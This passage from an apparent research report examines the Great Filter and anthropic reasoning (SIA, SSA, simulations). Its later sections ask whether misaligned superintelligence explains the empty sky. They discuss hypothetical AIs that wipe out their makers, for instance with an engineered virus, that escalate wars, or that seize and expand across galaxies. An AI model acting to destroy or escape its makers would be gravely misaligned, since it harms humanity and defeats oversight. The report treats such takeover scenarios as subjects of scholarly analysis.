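Ordinary evidence would have to be extremely strong to outweigh SIA's support for a large future filter. In a thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) considers someone who thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that half of the filter is ahead, and otherwise expects the future filter to stop at most nine civilisations in ten. If the whole filter is a factor of 10<sup>22</sup>, half of it is a factor of 10<sup>11</sup>. The unlikely case then contains at least ten billion times as many human-stage civilisations as the others, so under SIA it becomes at least ten times as likely as all the others combined.

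Hanson, who named the Great Filter and already accepted SIA, wrote in *Very Bad News* that the argument drastically raised his estimate of humanity's risk. The argument also made him more eager to improve refuges where some people could survive a catastrophe.

### Does it matter when we appeared?

Armstrong first accepted the argument, then objected that it ignores time. A civilisation that appeared 2,000 years after its galaxy formed and saw no aliens could reasonably conclude that it was early, but one that appeared after a trillion years and saw none would have overwhelming evidence of a filter. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, so SIA should count only civilisations that reach our stage at about the same time as we did. SIA then implies that there are probably many such civilisations now, but not directly that there were many in the past, and only those earlier ones would have had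 time to expand and reach us.

Armstrong's example is a galaxy where life takes several billion years to get started but nothing ever stops it. The galaxy is now full of civilisations at our level, all about to expand. SIA favours this galaxy as much as one with the same number of civilisations at our level but a late filter.

Grace replied that she only needs SIA for inferences about the present and the past. If we can work out where the filter has been so far, it is probably still there. Her argument also doesn't change if the proportions of late-filter and early-filter civilisations stay the same over time.

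Since SIA doesn't distinguish between Armstrong's galaxy and a late filter, the choice depends on how plausible each was to begin with. A civilisation could settle the galaxy in at most about 100 million years, while the ages of Earth-like planets differ by billions. Almost all of these planets would have to produce civilisations within a very short period for nobody to have expanded yet. Such close timing seems much less likely than a late filter, unless someone can name a process that would cause it.

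Armstrong also showed that the result depends on the starting probabilities. If the early-filter worlds are large enough to contain as many human-stage civilisations as the late-filter ones, SIA has no effect. Grace answered with an example about two urns, one with only odd-numbered balls and one with both odd and even. Someone draws an unknown number of balls from one urn, and number 17 is among them. This is evidence for the odd-numbered urn, although you could cancel it by assuming that people draw twice as many balls from the mixed one. There is no obvious reason to assume this, or that universes with early filters are larger. Armstrong still suspected that SIA would raise the chance of doom, but only slightly.

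*[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises and then withdraws another objection, that we know too much about Earth for other civilisations to matter. Nobody on another planet within any reasonable distance has our exact experiences, so there is only one place nearby where we could be, however many aliens there are. But if an early filter leaves life on one planet in four and a late filter leaves it on all four, the chance of life on Earth is 1/4 with the early filter and 1 with the late one. Our existence therefore favours the late filter by four to one, even though Earth is unique.

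### Olson and Ord's calculation

Olson and Ord replace the three planets with a model of the whole universe, in which timing is explicit. It extends Olson's earlier model by writing α, the rate at which expanding civilisations appear, as γ × q, where γ is the rate at which human-stage civilisations appear in unoccupied space. (Strictly, γ and α are peak rates, because the rate rises and falls with the formation of planets, after a delay of several billion years for evolution.) The derivation goes like this:

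1. Every expanding civilisation spreads in all directions at the same speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light. It fills a sphere whose volume is v³ times the volume that light would have covered in the same time.
2. A place is still empty today if no expansion began near enough and early enough to reach it. The expected number that could have done so is γqv³s, where s is the constant from Olson's model. Because expansions begin independently of each other, the chance that there were none is e<sup>−γqv³s</sup>. This is also the fraction of space that is unoccupied.
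3. The number of civilisations like ours, which appear today in empty space, is proportional to γ × e<sup>−γqv³s</sup>. SIA multiplies the probability of each combination of γ, q and v by this number.
4. Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude as equally likely. This is called a log-uniform prior, and it makes the starting probability of each value proportional to 1/γ.
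5. The γ from step 3 cancels the 1/γ from step 4, which leaves e<sup>−γqv³s</sup> × P(q) × P(v), where P(q) and P(v) are whatever we believed about q and v beforehand.
6. Adding this up over all values of γ gives

P(q) × P(v) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−γqv³s</sup> dγ = P(q) × P(v) / (qv³s)

The constant s is the same for every q and v, so it cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. SIA therefore changes P(q) to P(q)/q and P(v) to P(v)/v³.

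Suppose q, the chance that a human-stage civilisation expands, is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5. If each civilisation is fifty times less likely to expand, there can be fifty times as many of them while the same amount of space stays empty, so we divide the probability of each value by q. This gives weights of 0.5/0.01 = 50 and 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the probability that q is 0.01 rises from 50 per cent to 50/51, or about 98 per cent. The chance that a random human-stage civilisation expands falls from about 26 per cent to about 2 per cent.

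The effect on speed is larger because volume grows with the cube of distance. If we start with equal probabilities for v = 0.1 and v = 0.9, the slower speed becomes 729 times as likely as the faster one, which gives it a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

The calculation needs a wide but not extreme range for γ. If q is at least 0.0001 and v at least 0.1, the range only has to run from well below 0.001 to well above 10,000 human-stage civilisations per billion years in each cube a billion light years across. For comparison, the Milky Way's supercluster has about 100,000 galaxies within half a billion light years.

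The answer is much more sensitive to how low we think q might be. If we treat every order of magnitude between 0.01 and 1 as equally likely, the average value of q after the update is about 5 per cent. Extending the range down to 0.0001 lowers that average to about 0.1 per cent. People who agree that q is probably high can therefore reach very different estimates if they disagree about just how unlikely very low values are.

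The Center on Long-Term Risk obtained the same P(q)/q rule from its more complicated model, which also varies how hard it is for life to develop and how long planets stay habitable. Of a million randomly drawn worlds, the one that best fits our observations has about 2.5 per cent of human-stage civilisations expanding. However, the model excludes values below 1 per cent, so the result couldn't have been much lower.

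The estimated frequency of expanding civilisations depends little on q, unless q is so low that it explains the empty sky by itself. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, finds that SIA and the empty sky together determine the chance that an Earth-like planet produces an expanding civilisation, with a median of about 4 in 10<sup>17</sup>. If q is ten times higher, the estimated chance of reaching the human stage is ten times lower, so this figure hardly changes.

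### Can harmless causes explain a low q?

Olson and Ord show that we can't assume q is low only because civilisations prefer to stay at home, which would be reassuring, because the SIA update applies to each independent obstacle separately. If q = q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub>, where q<sub>1</sub> is the chance of surviving until expansion is possible and q<sub>2</sub> is the chance of expanding after that, the update divides P(q<sub>1</sub>) by q<sub>1</sub> and P(q<sub>2</sub>) by q<sub>2</sub>.

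For example, suppose q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. After the update, each has a 90 per cent chance of being 0.1, so the average chance of survival falls from 50 to 18 per cent. The average chance that a survivor expands falls by the same amount.

SIA raises only the extinction risks that stop expansion, so Olson and Ord's conclusion that it raises every independent risk of human extinction, as long as all civilisations face it, is too broad. A plague that leaves an empty planet stops expansion, but an AI that kills its makers and takes over their galaxy does not. "Survival" in the example must therefore include the survival of an AI successor. Whether misaligned AI could be part of the filter depends on a separate question, how much of q belongs to such successors.

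### What would change the estimate

Astronomers could correct the estimate of v by searching distant galaxies, because slow expansions should be visible long before they arrive. The expected number of visible expansions is γq(1 − v³)s, so the chance that a perfect survey finds none is e<sup>−γq(1−v³)s</sup>. Multiplying this by the e<sup>−γqv³s</sup> from step 5 gives e<sup>−γqs</sup>, which doesn't contain v, so if such a survey found none, our beliefs about speed would return to what they were before we used SIA.

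An imperfect survey restores only part of it. If the survey would notice a fraction d of visible expansions, the update becomes P(v)/(v³ + d(1 − v³)). With equal starting probabilities for 0.1 and 0.9 of the speed of light, the results are:

| Share of visible expansions the survey would notice | Probability of the slower speed after finding none |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 98.5 per cent |
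| 10 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 63 per cent |
| All | 50 per cent |

Olson and Ord don't estimate what share existing observations would have noticed.

The same survey doesn't measure q, because the number of visible expansions depends on γ × q. A universe with many civilisations that rarely expand would look the same as one with few civilisations that often do. Integrating e<sup>−γqs</sup> over all values of γ gives 1/(qs), which still depends on q. If we found expansions, we could work out v from their shape, but not how many other civilisations had failed to expand.

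Humanity's own successful expansion would return the distribution over q to the prior, P(q). That expansion has probability q, so updating on it multiplies P(q)/q by q. In the earlier example, the odds of 50 to 1 in favour of q = 0.01 would return to even. Olson and Ord note that this evidence would come too late to be useful, since by then humanity would already have survived whatever the filter was.

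They do suggest an earlier test. SIA predicts both a low q and a low v, so if very fast spacecraft prove practical, the prediction about q becomes less credible too. For example, they expect Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes at a fifth of the speed of light, to meet unforeseen difficulties. This test is rather weak because a tiny probe doesn't have to stop, build copies of itself or survive a journey between galaxies, so its success would show little about the speed of expansion. Its failure would also show little, since engineering projects often fail for ordinary reasons.

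### If most people like us are simulated

This section has so far assumed that everyone with our evidence lives on a real planet at the human stage. Xu and Shulman point out that expanding civilisations might simulate people like us, and that these people would count under SIA. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites an estimate by Bostrom that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, could support 10<sup>29</sup> simulated human lives per second. A civilisation that used one part in 10<sup>17</sup> of those resources for one second could simulate ten times as many lives as the total number of humans who have ever lived, which is about 10<sup>11</sup>.

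This reverses the argument, because if nearly every civilisation fails, few are left to run the simulations. Xu and Shulman suppose that an expanding civilisation would create a trillion times as many people like us per galaxy as would live in a galaxy full of doomed civilisations. SIA then favours expansion and simulation by a trillion to one. Doubts about whether simulated people would be conscious make little difference, because even a small chance that they would be is multiplied by an enormous number.

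Olson and Ord's formula gives the same result. If each expanding civilisation simulates a fixed number of people like us, the total number of such people is proportional to γ × q × e<sup>−γqv³s</sup>. The extra q cancels the division by q, leaving P(q) unchanged. Xu and Shulman conclude that SIA implies we are almost certainly in a simulation, but says little about whether unsimulated civilisations face a late filter. They don't endorse SIA, but argue that anyone who accepts its extreme conclusions about the filter has no good reason to reject its extreme conclusions about simulations.

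Finnveden answered in the comments that this runs together four questions:

| Question | Answer under SIA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Are we in a simulation? | Almost certainly | Simulated people with our evidence could vastly outnumber unsimulated ones |
| If we are, do most unsimulated civilisations fail to expand? | Not necessarily | The number of simulations depends on how much of the universe is settled, not on how many civilisations failed |
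| If we aren't, do most unsimulated civilisations fail to expand? | Yes | Leaving out simulated people brings back Grace's argument |
| If we are, will our own simulated civilisation fail to expand? | Almost certainly | Simulating an expansion costs far more than simulating a young civilisation, so most simulations end earlier |

The outlook for humanity is bad either way. Finnveden thinks the second question in the table hardly matters for our decisions, because it isn't about our own world. But it matters a great deal for estimating how many civilisations expand. Xu and Shulman are right that a follower of SIA should be nearly certain of being simulated, and so should have no strong view about q among unsimulated civilisations.

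The possibility that we aren't simulated may still deserve more attention than its probability suggests, because our choices could then affect whole galaxies rather than a simulation that is about to end. The discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's model distinguishes three meanings of "doom": the end of a simulation, an AI that destroys humanity, and a future in which no intelligence ever leaves Earth.

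### Without the Self-Indication Assumption

In her thesis, Grace applies other anthropic rules to the same problem and finds that they often also favour a larger future filter. Her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, reports that conditioning on the existence of someone with exactly your experiences gives much the same answer as SIA. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the result depends on the reference class.

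Her three worlds show how much. The table gives the probability that the filter is ahead of us, starting from 33 per cent and again assuming that every planet contributes one observer at each stage it reaches:

| Rule and reference class | With three planets | With a million planets |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, human stage only | 33 per cent | 33 per cent |
| SSA, human stage and later | 43 per cent | 50 per cent |
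| SSA, all three stages | 45 per cent | 60 per cent |
| SIA | 60 per cent | More than 99.99 per cent |

SSA favours a late filter much less strongly than SIA does, or not at all. It can favour one as strongly if expanding civilisations are very populous and their members belong in the reference class. This is the doomsday argument applied to civilisations. With a million planets, and a million times as many people in the expanding civilisation as in each human-stage one, SSA also makes a late filter more than 99.99 per cent likely.

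Under SSA with a reference class of only human-stage civilisations, the empty sky still limits N × q, but a small enough N can satisfy that limit whatever the value of q. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's model, this form of SSA gives a 64 to 92 per cent probability that we are alone in the observable universe, depending on the starting assumptions. SIA gives less than 0.1 per cent when the model leaves out simulations. If we are alone, we have to estimate q from what we know about spacecraft, catastrophes and the reasons for expanding.

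Some people reject SIA as a rule for belief but would still act as if the filter were late, because universes with late filters contain more copies of us and a good decision there helps more people. *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010) argues that Hanson's interest in refuges makes sense on these grounds. Under Armstrong's decision theory, anyone who cares about total welfare should also act as if the filter were late.

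Finnveden adds that this effect largely cancels out if most of what matters lies in the far future, because each copy then has less chance of influencing it. Suppose a universe has either 1,000 civilisations, each with a chance q = 0.001 of expanding, or two with q = 0.5, and all of them make the same choice as we do. The expected number of expansions is one in either case. A policy that raises every civilisation's chance by a tenth of its current value adds 0.1 expected expansions in either universe, so the number of copies makes no difference. But a refuge that adds 0.001 to every civilisation's chance adds one expected expansion in the first universe, where the filter is late, and only 0.002 in the second.

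## Whether misaligned superintelligence could explain the empty sky

Misaligned superintelligence could be the near-universal cause that a late Great Filter needs, but it might not leave the sky empty. Any species with computers might eventually build a superintelligence, which could then wipe that species out. However, an AI that can kill its makers can probably also build spacecraft. If it spread across the galaxy, the sky would be no emptier than if its makers had survived and spread themselves.

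### Garrett's AI filter

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) presented the idea to the intelligence community. The astronomer Garrett (2024) developed it in more detail in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, describing two ways AI could end a civilisation.

Garrett describes two ways AI could destroy a civilisation. The first doesn't require superintelligence. Rival groups build AI into their weapons and let it make military decisions in real time, and a conflict escalates far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps into a nuclear war that destroys both the species and its AI. In the second, a superintelligence develops too fast for anyone to oversee it. Living things need a lot of space and energy, so an AI whose main goal is efficient computation may treat them as a nuisance and get rid of them, for instance by releasing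 an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines, because a superintelligence would gain little from slow biological parts that are hard to maintain.

A species with settlements on several planets would be safer. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from it, and the species could test advanced AI in isolated places. But Garrett expects AI to surpass human intelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or even centuries. AI mostly needs data and computing power, whereas space travel runs into limits on energy, materials and what bodies can endure. Garrett expects every civilisation to develop advanced AI before it settles other planets, so that a typical one lasts only 100 to 200 years after it starts to use radio.

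Garrett then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 per year, and Garrett uses an optimistic 0.1 for the biological and technological factors combined. With these values, the Milky Way produces a new civilisation about once a century, and the number that exist at any moment is 0.01 times their lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations. Today's radio telescopes see only a small part of the sky at once, so they would be very unlikely to find so few.

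This could reasonably explain the lack of radio signals, although searches have covered so little that it hardly needs explaining. The absence of settlers is much harder to explain. At one per century, the galaxy would have produced about 100 million civilisations in ten billion years. If none of them has settled it, each civilisation's chance of expanding can't be much more than one in 100 million. A short average lifetime doesn't guarantee a chance that low, because a few civilisations could still last much longer. If one in a million settled a second planet before building superintelligence and went on to expand, there would have been a hundred expansions.

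Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He treats the absence of galaxy-wide civilisations as further evidence of a filter. That absence fits a war that destroys everyone, including the AI, but it fits a superintelligence that releases a virus and survives only if something reliably stops the superintelligence as well.

### The visibility objection

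Lewis's *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* starts from a remark by Hanson. While discussing what might stop civilisations from making visible use of the resources around them, Hanson adds that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An AI that kills its makers and takes over their galaxy has passed through the whole filter, so it can't also be the filter.

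Grace argues in *SIA says AI is no big threat* that if humanity builds an AI that reshapes the reachable universe, then everything that makes such AIs rare must lie in our past. Otherwise some earlier civilisation would have built one, and our part of the universe would already look different.

According to Lewis, this means that two common beliefs, that the filter is ahead of us and that misaligned AI is the main danger, count against each other. If the filter is ahead of us, most civilisations like ours must end without producing an AI that expands, so people who are confident of this should doubt that misaligned AI is the main danger. Those who are confident that it is the main danger should think that most of the filter is behind us, because otherwise there would be many civilisations like ours, and we should be able to see their AIs, or one of them would have killed us.

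Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, starts from the more than 10<sup>20</sup> old stars we can see, none of which has produced a visible expansion. If even a tenth of the filter, measured in orders of magnitude, is still ahead of us, humanity has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever starting such an expansion. This limit applies to every kind of expansion, including one by an AI that has killed us.

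*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that if humanity is typical, something must limit the growth of civilisations like ours, and takes this as a reason not to worry about an AI that consumes resources without end. The post acknowledges that the limit could still be that civilisations destroy themselves.

The visibility objection shows that expanding AI doesn't explain the empty sky, but such AI could still be likely once a civilisation exists. Lewis illustrates this with a case in which a planet has one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of producing intelligent life, which then has one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would be empty, and AI would still be extremely dangerous. A commenter on the forum version, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, adds that researchers who worried about unfriendly AI had never offered it as an explanation for the filter.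 They thought it made the puzzle worse, since it gives a doomed civilisation another way to be noticed.

### What the empty sky limits

To state the objection exactly, we can split the expansion probability, q, into two parts. Let a be the chance that a human-stage civilisation leads to an aligned expansion, either by the civilisation itself or by an AI that does what its makers want. Let m* be the chance that it leads to an expansion by a misaligned superintelligence. Then q = a + m*, and the absence of arrivals means that N × (a + m*) can't be much more than one.

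This limits the total but not the ratio of m* to a. The four cases below fit an empty sky equally well:

| Human-stage civilisations (N) | Chance of aligned expansion (a) | Chance of misaligned expansion (m*) | Expected arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 1 |

The asterisk distinguishes m*, the share of all civilisations that produce an expanding misaligned AI, from the misalignment rate, m. If half of civilisations build superintelligence, 80 per cent of those lose control of it, and a quarter of the misaligned AIs expand, then m is 0.8 but m* is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1.

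The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) lowers both kinds of expansion together. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one where a and m* are both 0.005 and one where they are both 0.5. Before the update, the chance that a civilisation like ours leads to a misaligned expansion is the average of 0.005 and 0.5, or about 25 per cent. The total q is 0.01 in the first world and 1 in the second. SIA and the empty sky together divide the probability of each world by its q, which makes the first world 100 times as likely as the second. The chance of a misaligned expansion is now

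(100/101) × 0.005 + (1/101) × 0.5 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. The chance of an aligned expansion falls from 25 to 1 per cent in exactly the same way. This is why *SIA says AI is no big threat* concludes that we are less likely than we thought to colonise space peacefully, and also less likely to do it "horribly".

The title of that post is too optimistic, though. In this example, the chance that nobody from Earth ever expands rises from about 50 to 98 per cent. That 98 per cent could include futures in which a misaligned AI kills everyone and then never expands. SIA makes that kind of AI more likely, along with any other disaster that leaves the sky empty.

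If two worlds have the same q, this update doesn't change their relative odds. Suppose that a is 0.4 and m* is 0.1 in the first world, while a is 0.1 and m* is 0.4 in the second. Both have a q of 0.5, so even odds between them stay even, although misaligned expansion is four times as likely in the second.

The empty sky can be evidence about the misalignment rate, m, if aligned and misaligned AIs differ in how often they expand. Suppose every civilisation builds superintelligence, and m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If all misaligned AIs expand but only a tenth of aligned civilisations do, the fraction that expand, q, is 0.19 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. Under SIA, the probability of the lower rate then rises from 50 to about 83 per cent. If instead all aligned civilisations expand and only a tenth of misaligned AIs do, the probability of the higher rate rises to about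 83 per cent. Nobody knows which kind expands more often, so for now the empty sky doesn't help us estimate m.

Grace adds that under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), an expanding AI becomes less likely if AIs belong in the reference class, but the doomsday argument makes it more likely if they don't.

### Armstrong's dilemma

In 2014 Armstrong turned the visibility objection into a dilemma, that either the filter is early or AI is hard. The argument is short:

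1. A civilisation that has developed AI can easily colonise the universe.
2. So the filter must strike before a civilisation develops AI.
3. If AI is easy, humanity has nearly developed it already.
4. So the filter is behind us, unless AI is hard.

If AI is hard, there could be a long period between the human stage and AI in which something else stops nearly everyone.

The second option looks much less plausible in late 2026 than it did in 2014. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but AI systems already do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors, which few people in 2014 would have expected so soon.

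Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers large language models an unlikely route to superintelligence because they don't sense and act in the physical world. Ellery thinks systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning might do better. If that is right, superintelligence could take longer, but "AI is hard" requires a much longer delay than a few decades or centuries. A civilisation that takes an extra 10,000 years still has plenty of time to fill the galaxy. The delay matters only if something destroys practically every civilisation during it.

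Colonising the universe also requires industry in space, which could take longer to develop than AI. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev sets the threshold at machines that can build, repair and launch things away from their home planet without regular supplies from it. He roughly estimates that humanity will reach it in 50 to 200 years. As early steps, he cites companies' plans, which he acknowledges are ambitions rather than results. They include a satellite for orbital data centres that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, intended for a constellation of up to a million. A superintelligence could presumably speed up this development, so the wait before expansion becomes possible is probably short by astronomical standards.

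A catastrophe, such as Garrett's AI-run war, could still fall within that period. Walton, in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, gives a reason why the danger might peak around now. A single disaster can now reach everybody, whereas humanity used to consist of groups that could barely reach each other, and distance will separate people again if humanity settles other planets.

That makes this a dangerous time, but a filter has to be almost perfectly reliable to explain the empty sky. Other species probably invent things in a different order, and some might build superintelligence before they have nuclear weapons or engineered germs. Only dangers that come from developing AI itself would reliably occur just before superintelligence. Wars also tend to leave survivors, who would have millions of years to rebuild and try again. If 99.99 per cent of the 100 million civilisations implied by Garrett's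 figures destroyed themselves just before superintelligence, 10,000 would still get past the filter.

If such a catastrophe were the filter after all, it would lower b, the fraction of civilisations that build superintelligence. Misaligned superintelligences would then be rare because all superintelligences would be rare, and m could have any value.

### AI that destroys its makers and goes no further

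Armstrong's first step could be wrong, because an AI that is able to expand might not do so. In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (2024), the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that intelligent machines may not want to spread. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for competing and multiplying, but it might not shape machines, so they needn't be aggressive or expansionist. Biological civilisations could then give way to AIs that stay where they originated, and we wouldn't notice them.

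Walton replies that expanding machines would undergo natural selection. They would have to copy themselves using local materials, and signals between distant stars take years to arrive, so the copies would gradually diverge. The ones that spread most would become the most common. An AI could avoid this only by not expanding, and it would have to make that choice before selection began. The argument shows that expansion would tend to continue once it began, but not that every AI would begin expanding.

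Walton's better objection is that this explanation is contrived. It requires AIs to be aggressive enough to eliminate their makers but then have no interest in anything beyond their own planet, and this must happen nearly every time. An AI that kills its makers because they use resources it wants would presumably also want the resources of the next star. In *Note that AI is certainly not a great filter*, one participant argues that many AIs could wipe out their makers without going on to colonise the universe. Another replies that an AI with almost any goal can achieve more of it with more energy, so it should try to capture the energy that stars are wasting.

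Some goals would give a misaligned AI little reason to expand. A comment on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* mentions an AI that finds a way to stimulate its own reward signal and then has no other goal. It might kill its makers to stop them from interfering, then stay near its power supply. Even this AI would have some reason to guard against asteroids, a dying star or a rival from elsewhere, which could eventually take it into space. *Against the Empire* (2008) describes a milder possibility, in which advanced civilisations remain compact, like city-states, and are hard to see from a distance. Either kind of AI could be common, but it could explain the empty sky only if practically all AIs were like it. If only one misaligned AI in 1,000 expanded, 100 million civilisations that each lost control of one would still have produced 100,000 expansions.

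An AI could also fail after destroying its makers. If it depended on their power stations and chip factories and killed them before it could run these itself, it would soon stop working. This seems possible for a powerful but badly flawed AI, and a commenter on Walton's post suggests that systems prone to errors in unfamiliar situations might destroy their makers and then themselves. But a superintelligence would presumably notice that it still needed its makers, and it could wait. Such failure is therefore a plausible end for some AIs that never quite become superintelligent, but it is a poor explanation for why we see no AIs at all.

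### Expanding quietly

An AI might also spread without doing anything we would notice, or it might see little reason to spread far. In 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued that AI would make large-scale expansion unattractive. In his account, civilisations hand more strategic decisions to AI as they become too complicated for their members to manage. He thinks much of the appeal of conquering a galaxy comes from prestige and romance, which a rational AI would ignore.

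Ivliev accepts that a rational AI would have no use for an empire but thinks it would still want backups. What is rational depends on the goal, and a civilisation that cares about its own survival or knowledge has a reason not to keep everything around one star. In his formula, backups are worth making when pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster that destroys everything in one place, V is the value of what would be lost and c is the cost of the backups.

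Spreading across the galaxy could take very few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules. Near Earth, that much sunlight falls on a square kilometre in about nine hours. There are around 10,000 target systems within 100 light years, so launching one probe a year would cover them in 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be a million to a billion probes within a few million years. They could cross the galaxy in about ten million years.

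Such probes would use little power, spend most of their time dormant and leave living planets alone. Ivliev expects an AI to strictly limit how the probes copy themselves, because uncontrolled copying would be dangerous for the AI too.

Ivliev thinks that if an old civilisation had passed the threshold anywhere within reach, there should be traces of it in or near the Solar System. Nobody has found any, so he considers it most likely that no such civilisation arose. All other explanations require every civilisation to hold back or stay hidden, because a single exception could seed a large region.

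The lack of traces is weak evidence so far, because people have hardly looked. Ellery argues that mining by self-copying probes on an asteroid would be hard to distinguish from natural processes. The Moon may be a better place to search, because any nuclear reactors that probes built there from lunar materials would have left unusual ratios of thorium to isotopes of neodymium or barium. If surveys found no such traces, quiet expansion would become less plausible.

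Quiet expansion seems more natural for a cautious, aligned civilisation than for a misaligned superintelligence. An AI that destroyed its makers to get their resources is unlikely to pass billions of stars and use almost nothing. It might keep quiet if it feared other civilisations, as in the "dark forest" hypothesis Ellery discusses, in which everyone hides because a more advanced neighbour might exterminate them. It might also have a goal that needs very little matter. Either way, it would have to leave Earth alone for as long as it had been here, and misalignment gives an AI no reason to protect other species' planets.

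Very quiet probes fall outside this report's definition of an expanding civilisation, which requires large-scale use of resources. They don't count towards q, and the limit on N × (a + m*) doesn't apply to them. A galaxy could therefore contain many quiet misaligned superintelligences, though they would control only a tiny share of its resources.

### Expansion near the speed of light

Someone watching an expansion from d light years away sees it start after d years, and the expansion itself arrives after d/v years, where v is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The warning time is therefore d × (1/v − 1) years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, this gives:

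| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Warning across the galaxy (100,000 light years) | Warning from a billion light years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 0.9 | 11,000 years | 110 million years |
| 0.99 | 1,000 years | 10 million years |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 1 million years |

A discussion under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* is about the bottom row. One participant guesses that a civilisation goes from being detectable to building superintelligence in less than 200 years. If its AI then expands at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, its neighbours have at most a few centuries to notice anything. Nearly every young civilisation would therefore see an empty sky, however common misaligned AI was.

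Other participants doubt that such speeds are possible. Gas and dust between the stars could destroy a probe, and nobody knows how it would slow down when it arrived. Particle accelerators push particles much closer to the speed of light than this, but a probe would also have to stop and build a factory.

The explanation has a flaw that matters more than the engineering. High speed would explain why we can't see anyone coming, but not why nobody has come. One participant points out that we would not see an empty sky if colonisers had already arrived, just as we would not if we could see them coming. Speed hardly matters within our own galaxy, because even a slow expansion would have had time to cross it many times.

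Faster expansion makes the limit stricter because it enlarges the region that N covers. If expansions travel at almost the speed of light rather than half that speed, the region is about eight times as large, and q has to be about eight times lower for Earth to have the same chance of being left alone.

High speed is a much better explanation for not seeing distant expansions, and Hanson and colleagues use it this way in their model of grabby civilisations. *Once we can see them, it's too late*, by Aaronson, states the consequence in its title. Any number of those civilisations, from none to all, could be misaligned superintelligences. Anyone who accepts SIA should doubt such high speeds until a thorough survey finds no slow expansions.

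### What searches have ruled out

Large-scale engineering should be visible because of its heat. An AI that surrounded a star with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, would have to release the energy it captured as waste heat. Ellery puts the sphere's temperature at 200 to 400 kelvin, which would make the star unusually bright in the infrared. Searches of data from two infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, found no Dyson spheres. Dust around young stars and red giants looks similar, so the searches could have missed some.

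Astronomers have also looked for whole galaxies where something has turned much of the starlight into waste heat. A survey called G-HAT searched for them in data from the WISE satellite, and Ivliev reports that it found no obvious cases. This counts against AIs having taken over entire galaxies and used most of their energy, at least in the galaxies surveyed and by the time the light we see left them. It doesn't exclude an AI that uses a small part of a galaxy's energy, or one that took over a galaxy a billion light years away within the last billion years.

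Finding such a galaxy wouldn't settle whether its owner was aligned, because waste heat depends on how much energy the owner uses, not on what the energy is for. Astronomers could learn from it that a + m* isn't zero and perhaps how fast expansions travel.

The first civilisation that astronomers find may be very unusual. In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, Kipping (2025) argues that first discoveries in astronomy are often extreme cases, because those are the easiest to see. The first confirmed planets outside the Solar System orbited a pulsar, the remains of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets known by December 2025 orbit one. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants near the end of their lives, although fewer than 1 per cent of all stars are. Kipping suggests that the first civilisation we detect will similarly be unusually "loud", and that it may be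 unstable or about to end. For example, a global nuclear war is the brightest event humanity could produce at present.

Kipping tests this with a simple model. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that ever become loud, t the fraction of their lives for which they stay loud, and R how many times brighter they are during that time. The ratio of loud to quiet civilisations among those we could detect is then about

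f × t × R<sup>3/2</sup>

The power is 3/2 because something four times as bright is visible from twice as far away, and so throughout eight times the volume. If f × t is one in a million, loud civilisations dominate when they are more than 10,000 times as bright as quiet ones.

A civilisation has only so much energy, which limits how bright a brief burst can be. If it releases a fraction α of its lifetime's energy while it is loud, R is about α/t. Suppose every civilisation is loud for a millionth of its life, or about four days in 10,000 years. In those four days, it would have to release at least about 1 per cent of all the energy it will ever use, which is a lot even for a civilisation that is destroying itself.

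As Kipping acknowledges, the model favours loud civilisations whether or not they are unstable. An AI that encloses stars could be extremely loud for billions of years. Humanity uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts and the Sun produces about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so an enclosed star would be about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> times as bright as we are. By the 3/2 rule, it would be detectable throughout a volume about 10<sup>20</sup> times larger, if instruments detected both in the same way. If expanding AIs were at all common within view, we would probably detect one of them first, long before we detected a four-day war. The lack of detections is therefore stronger evidence against expanding AIs than against civilisations that destroy themselves just before they can build one.

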